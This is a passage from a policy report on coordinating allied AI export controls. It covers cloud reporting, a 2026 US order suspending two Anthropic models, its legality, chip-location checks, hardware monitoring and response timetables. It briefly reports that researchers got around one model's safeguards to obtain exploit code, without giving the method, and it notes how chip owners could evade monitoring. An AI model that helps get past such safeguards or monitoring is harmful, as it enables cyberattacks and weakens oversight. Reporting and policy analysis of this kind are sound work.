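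The allies would also have to share their records. If five countries each allowed a rival's companies to rent up to 760 H100s without sharing records, those companies could rent 3,800 in total, rather than the 760 allowed under a single shared limit.

### What cloud companies can report about their customers

A rule based on where a customer's parent company is headquartered works only if the cloud company knows who the customer is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, is much milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

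Identity checks would be fairly easy to introduce because cloud companies already collect most of the information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips, notes that billing systems record chip type, hours used, power drawn and network traffic. A company could warn officials when a customer reached, say, half of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

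Software can also use this kind of data to estimate what a customer is doing. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide their activity, and researchers have not systematically tested how well the method works when customers do.

Billing records do not cover companies that own their chips, and each cloud company sees only its own customers. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a common reporting rule for them would give allies information on much of it within weeks. The rule would also be easier to defend at home than a ban, because no company would lose business.

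### The order of June 2026

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that buyers will get around any single point of control, so the United States and its partners should limit access to models as well as computing power. Two months after the article appeared, Washington cut off access to two models because they were useful in cyberattacks. AI acceleration played no part in the decision.

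On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Compliance Week.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

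Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) recounts that their report reached the government, apparently with a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence for foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and the worldwide shutdown that followed left customers with only Anthropic's older models.

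Anthropic complied but argued that the government had overreacted. Its later tests found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but if the tests were sound, the order kept allies from using a model because of a capability that a Chinese model also had.

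On 26 June a second letter partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use it again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, the version most customers had used.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models,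 and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the restrictions again.

### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly often. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually require a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment to get a licence before supplying particular customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

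Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on two provisions. One is a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The model's hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for fearing that it might reach those services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the department had never used it to restrict people from everywhere else.

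The bigger legal question is whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner is an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot probably does not release the technology. The user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release.

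The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting a huge number of the model's answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

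The president's emergency powers were not clearly a better basis, because the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The department's position also contains an awkward contradiction, since it acted as though it already had power over remote access while Congress was considering a bill to provide it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the courts with nothing to decide. The law has since become less settled, because the November rule deleted the only entry for model weights on the American control list, which dated from January 2025 and which the Trump administration had never enforced. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary entry with technical criteria. Allies would need something similar,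 since they cannot copy a private letter to one company.

### How allied users lost access

Businesses and government offices in allied countries usually had no right to compensation for the sudden shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski write that work stopped in the middle of tasks at companies that had built the models into their daily operations. The department had published no criteria for the order and made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

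Allies also waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. The first organisations to get it back were all American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for partners abroad. Anthropic had already chosen those partners to help defend important software, so the delay weakened the defences that the order was supposed to protect.

In public, allied leaders responded mostly with warnings. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Some members of European parliaments called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, European and Asian customers began to look for more predictable suppliers, including Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

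Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Training a leading AI model is too expensive for most countries, so fewer of them can respond by building their own. But they can move some of their work to Chinese models, which would reduce Washington's influence from controlling access.

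### What consultation could have changed

The order showed that the United States can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, but has little control over the consequences when neither the government nor the company has prepared. The government meant to exclude only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because nobody had built a system for telling them apart.

Preparation could fix much of this. AI companies could keep a current list of organisations in allied countries whose identity they have verified, and the government could exempt those organisations in the first letter. A call to allied governments a few hours beforehand would have given hospitals and power companies time to switch to another model. Neither step requires a treaty, and both would provide some of the guaranteed access that allies are likely to demand after a warning.

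The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) criticises any use of export controls for this purpose, since the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law and the government has to stretch laws written for other things. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading and that Washington should regulate it at home. Their argument fits AI acceleration particularly well, because cutting off a company's foreign customers would not affect the models it uses only internally. It would only deny a rival a capable research assistant and a source of answers for distillation.

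The June letter restricted work inside Anthropic in one way, by covering foreign employees who were not permanent residents. This is the closest export law has come to slowing AI research at an American company. A government that wanted to slow research would be unlikely to do so by restricting researchers according to nationality.

Restrictions on access also lose value as freely available models improve. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. No government could recall the weights after their release. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. So in the summer of 2026, access controls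 could still protect a considerable lead, at least in cyberattacks.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes published those results together on 23 July, one week after the announcement. After an acceleration warning, allies could use the same arrangement to confirm a technical claim quickly if the company gave both institutes access.

### Proving where a chip is

Rules on cloud companies and model developers do not reach a smuggled chip, which sits in a data centre that no ally can inspect. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, is meant to make such chips easier to detect. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, advanced chips be fitted with a way to check their location. Sellers would have to report any evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. If the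 final text kept that period and the president signed it on 20 December, the requirement would start by 18 June 2027.

The most practical way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to reply to a server, which sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away (300 × 4, divided by 2 for the round trip). A chip in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply.

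A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because a congested network can delay a message even from the next building. An owner can also keep the chip offline. The method therefore works best for clearing honest owners, so inspectors can concentrate on chips that reply late or not at all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says timing checks should soon be possible and cites an estimate that running them from a few dozen servers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure section that could sign the replies, so some installed chips could take part after a software update.

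In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips' use, faults and location. Nvidia says that its chips contain no hidden tracking or off-switch. Customers install the software themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to do so. It would help enforce export controls only if governments made it a condition of sale, and even then it would cover newly sold chips much better than those already in use.

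### What installed chips can prove, and what needs new ones

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in an approved data centre in Singapore would pass every timing test even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it. To verify an agreement that limits how anyone uses AI chips, allies would need other evidence, much of which depends on hardware that does not exist yet. The ratings below come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026.

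| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Available now |
| Electricity use | That a large computing site is running, but not what it is doing | Available now |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are on the site | Available now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Timed messages | That a chip is within a certain distance | Soon, through software |
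| Chip registry | Who has owned a chip since it left the factory | Soon |
| Secure reports from a chip | What work the chip did | Needs research; current versions do not cover many chips working together |
| Meter built into a chip | How many calculations the chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
| Off-switch built into a chip | Nothing; it stops a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research and new chips |

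Most of the methods that are ready now show where chips are and who pays for them, while methods that would show whether somebody had trained a forbidden model are years away. The H100 contains counters that track its calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's internal software might alter the results. The counters would be good enough for a cloud company that wants to cooperate, but not for checking a rival government.

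A registry is more promising because so few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could produce chips below 14 nanometres. If those factories recorded every chip, allies would know how many existed and who first bought them. For chips sold earlier, allies would have to combine Nvidia's sales records with declarations from owners. Smuggled chips would show up as a difference between the two, so governments would know how many were missing but not where they had gone.

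Off-switches would give allies the most power over installed chips, so they are the hardest to agree on. In one version of offline licensing, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. If Washington alone issued the licences, it could do to every data centre in Europe what it did to Fable 5, and after June 2026 European governments are unlikely to accept that. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how those governments would decide, or what would happen to a data centre if one of them failed to reply.

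## Setting a timetable

Past attempts to align export controls took from three weeks to more than a year to bring the controls into law in every important state. Day 0 in the table is the first public move: an American rule in the Russia and equipment cases, a Spanish order in the quantum computer case, a letter to the company in the Anthropic case, and the introduction of the bill in the MATCH Act case.

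| Case and day 0 | Preparation before day 0 | Political agreement | Legal effect in the slowest key state | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 24 February 2022 | About eight months | Before day 0 | Day 22 (Japan) | By day 34, US exports of covered goods down 99% |
| Chipmaking equipment, 7 October 2022 | Years of American requests, no shared text | Day 112 | Day 329 (Netherlands) | About day 450, when the Dutch transition ended |
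| Quantum computers, 26 May 2023 | Secret talks of unknown length | Apparently before day 0 | Day 468 (United States) | Little trade to stop |
| MATCH Act, 2 April 2026 | Years of talks, no published terms | None by day 247 | Day 412, if the president signs on 20 December | Unknown |
| Anthropic's models, 12 June 2026 | None with allies | None | No allied rule | Day 0 |

The Russia controls took about nine months, from June 2021, when officials began comparing laws and licensing practice, to Japan's ban. They seem to have taken three weeks only if the count starts with the invasion. Nine months is not much less than the 329 days between the first American equipment rule and the Dutch one. But the allies did most of their arguing over Russia before it knew which goods it would lose, while Chinese chipmakers could buy machines throughout the equipment talks.

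The approach of war also sped up the preparation. Takayama quotes Denis Redonnet, a senior European Commission official, as saying that the EU and the United States had "leapfrogged" what they were planning less than six months before. Japan had less to build on. It agreed to set up a commercial partnership with the United States in November 2021, but the partnership's meeting on 8 April 2022, which discussed export controls, came three weeks after Japan's own ban began.

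Acting alone is much faster. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its shutdown on the day of the June order. The episode lasted 18 days, less time than Japan needed to bring its Russia ban into force.

The MATCH Act has not yet produced an agreement. On 30 November 2026, day 242, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He added that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely on an equal footing, so the dispute has not ended cooperation.

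### The quantum controls: a shared text without a deadline

A quantum computer that is large and reliable enough could break common forms of encryption. Between 2023 and 2024, several allies restricted exports of these computers. Spain did so on 26 May 2023. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research network DFN, dates France's controls to February 2024, Britain's to April, Canada's to May and Germany's to July. The Netherlands also adopted controls, and the United States followed on 5 September 2024.

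PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* found that the French, Spanish, Dutch and Canadian export rules on quantum computers matched the British rules word for word, including the threshold of 34 qubits and a low error rate. When the United States published its version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) referred to "broad technical agreement" among its partners, but nobody has said when they reached it.

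The quantum computing controls drew little dispute, mainly because companies and governments had little to lose. Even the best publicly known quantum computers were too small and error-prone to break encryption, so companies had few sales at risk. The rules also named no target country, and no ally gained customers when another restricted its exports. The United States published its rules after several of its partners, so it could hardly be accused of pressuring them to follow. Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024) lists eight countries whose recent controls the American ones matched.

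The American rule also made some concessions. It let foreign researchers in the United States keep working with certain controlled technology, subject to annual reports, and gave exporters of quantum items 60 days to comply for some destinations. The complaints that did arise were mostly about governments' refusal to give the scientific reasons for the threshold.

The US rule covered exports worldwide but exempted countries with similar measures, including Japan and the Netherlands, as Fortune (2024) reported. The bureau keeps a public table showing which countries qualify for which items. Allies could use the same method for AI. If South Korea had matching controls on memory chips but not yet on rented computing power, it could get an exemption for the chips immediately and one for computing power later.

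The American rule came 468 days after the Spanish order, even though the governments seem to have settled the wording early. An agreed text evidently doesn't make governments act quickly. In 2022 the allies had a text and an invasion that forced them to use it. The quantum group had a text but no deadline, and the equipment negotiators started with neither. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the quantum governments had less reason to hurry because there was hardly any trade to stop. With AI chips, a gap of 468 days would let a rival keep buying from whichever supplier imposed controls last.

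### What a delay costs in AI progress

METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days. For a 150-day delay, that is 2^1.36, or about 2.6. The next table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster trend.

| Delay | What took or would take this long | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
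|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | Japan's Russia ban | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 112 days | Agreement on chipmaking equipment | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 150 days | The MATCH Act's deadline | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 5.5 times |
| 329 days | The first Dutch equipment rule | 2.9 times | 8 times | 42 times |

The seven-month figure is the trend METR (2026) originally found for 2019 to 2025. The two-month figure is hypothetical and would require progress to speed up by another factor of 1.8. It is still worth planning for because Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

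The best public models have reached a horizon of 27 hours. At the current rate, it would grow to about 31 hours during a 22-day delay and to about 215 hours, or more than five working weeks, after 329 days. If the horizon doubled every two months, it would exceed half a working year after those 329 days.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how dangerous a model is. A model whose horizon has grown eightfold is not eight times as likely to help with a cyberattack or to escape human control. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model works alone for 27 hours, since models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone familiar with the work would often need less time, so the horizon may overstate how much of that person's work a model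 could do.

The measurements are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR had then timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. He also could not rule out that METR had used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

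The trend could change in either direction. Naam argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the length of useful research tasks might grow less than threefold during a 329-day delay. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain hard to establish for work that can't be checked automatically. Allies would be unwise to base their deadlines on any one of these trends.

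Counting chips gives a second measure of delay that doesn't depend on METR. Even without stockpiling, the hypothetical rival that starts with 100 units of compute and imports 6 a month would bring in about 4 units during a 22-day delay and 65 during a 329-day one.

### A schedule with preparation

In this hypothetical schedule, day 1 is the date of the warning. By then, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany have agreed on the text of their rules and on the evidence that would bring them into force. Congress has passed a law requiring American developers to submit large training runs and large-scale AI research done by AI systems for review.

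| Day | Step and owner | Sign of failure | Fallback | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensing offices stop approving listed chips and machines for the rival and suspend unused licences | Customs data show a rush of shipments from one member | The United States applies its own controls to that member's exports | The hold ends on day 30 unless ministers confirm it |
| 7 | British and American testing institutes deliver a joint finding, and ministers meet within 72 hours | The company withholds data, or the estimate's low end shows no acceleration | Members keep compulsory reporting and the institutes test again | Second finding by day 30 |
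| 30 | Trade ministers bring the rules on chips, machines, servicing and rentals into force | One member has not published its rule | Other members limit chip sales to its data centres | The rules expire on day 210 unless four of the six renew them |
| 90 | A joint office of export control officials publishes figures on shipments and rentals | Rentals move to a third country, or an American developer skips its review | Members cap chip sales to that country; if a developer is at fault, they may resume licensing | New figures every 90 days |
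| 330 | Heads of government decide whether to renew the controls, trade them for an agreement or end them | Unserviced machines still run and the rival's own chip output is rising fast | Members offer to lift the controls in return for inspections | Renewed rules expire on day 390 |

The temporary hold on day 1 lets the allies act before they are certain the warning is right. If the $9 billion of ASML sales that the MATCH Act puts at risk is a yearly figure, a 30-day hold would delay about $740 million of them. Most of those sales could go ahead later if the warning proved wrong. Dutch rules cannot single out a country, so the Dutch office would have to leave the relevant applications undecided and suspend existing licences one by one.

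The day 7 deadline for the finding would be the hardest to meet. The two institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its announcement, but METR says its own time-horizon tests usually take at least one to two weeks. A finding about acceleration also requires company records. The testers would therefore have to start while the government was still deciding whether to issue the warning, so more people would know about it in advance. If the news leaked, the rival could place large orders before day 1.

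The American rules could be in force by day 30, even if officials were still collecting comments. The United States used this kind of interim rule for quantum computers and for remote access in November 2026, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports. South Korea and Taiwan are less predictable because neither has tested its powers on a joint measure like this.

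The figures due on day 90 would show whether anyone was enforcing the rules. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about American officials' capacity to enforce November's rule in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A joint office could divide that work among its members.

Reviews also need to be more frequent than in existing proposals. The first US House version of the MATCH Act would have officials update the equipment list only once a year. At the current rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year but less than twofold in 90 days.

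The American controls in the day 1 fallback resemble those in the MATCH Act, but each ally would have accepted them in advance. An ally that broke its promise could still complain, though it would find it harder to argue that the controls were imposed on it.

### A schedule without preparation

If the allies have agreed on nothing before the warning, Washington has to take the first steps. The other governments still have to judge the evidence, choose a purpose and write the rules.

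| Day | Step and owner | Sign of failure | Fallback | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US commerce secretary sends is-informed letters to chip, cloud and AI companies | Companies cut off allied customers as well | The department exempts named allied organisations | The letters lapse on day 30 unless a published rule replaces them |
| 7 | The US national security adviser shows allies the evidence and asks them to hold licences | Allies ask for months to make their own assessments, or object in public | Washington asks only for compulsory reporting and refusals of goods already listed | Reply due by day 30 |
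| 30 | Export control officials start drafting a common list | The rival's orders jump | Each government caps monthly shipments per buyer at last year's average | The caps end when the final rules begin |
| 90 | Heads of government seek agreement on written terms | A key government rejects the terms or will not set a starting date | Washington proceeds with the willing and exempts them from its own controls | Terms reviewed on day 270 |
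| 330 | The slowest ally's rule takes effect | Companies deliver large orders under old licences | The ally adds quantity limits to those licences | New technical finding by day 360 |

Most of these warning signs have already appeared. The June order cut off allied users on the first day, as Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), and Chinese buyers took a much larger share of ASML's machines after the Dutch announced controls. Expecting a leaders' meeting to succeed on day 90 is also optimistic, since agreement on chipmaking equipment took 112 days.

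Even on the unprepared schedule, the United States can restrict most advanced AI chips and access to American models on day 1, so not every measure would come 300 days later. The later dates matter most for Dutch and Japanese machines, for servicing, and for rental customers whom only a local government can check. The hypothetical rival would therefore probably import far fewer than 65 extra units before day 330, though smuggling would be easier while allied customs officers had no rules of their own to enforce.

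A technical finding made in the first week would be almost a year old when the last ally's rule took effect. Ministers can use the new finding, due by day 360, to justify changing or dropping a measure designed for much weaker models, or to defend the measure in court if an exporter argues that the original emergency has passed.

### When preparation would have to start

If the allies began in December 2026 and took eight months, as they did before the invasion of Ukraine, they would finish in August 2027. At the current rate, time horizons would be about 4.6 times as long by then. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, it might already exist when the allies finish.

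The allies would do best to prepare the quickest measures first. Each licensing office could draft its 30-day hold within weeks, because the hold applies to goods already on its list. The testing institutes could negotiate access to company records at the same time. The shared entries for chips and machines would come next, since the members already control much of this equipment and mainly need to settle the differences. A common rule on rentals would take longest because governments outside the United States may need new laws, but they could start from the American text of November 2026.

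The governments also need a forum for this work. Japan, the United States, Britain and other countries announced plans in November to strengthen the security of the AI supply chain, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). Their officials could use that cooperation to draft the texts, provided that the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany took part in the drafting.
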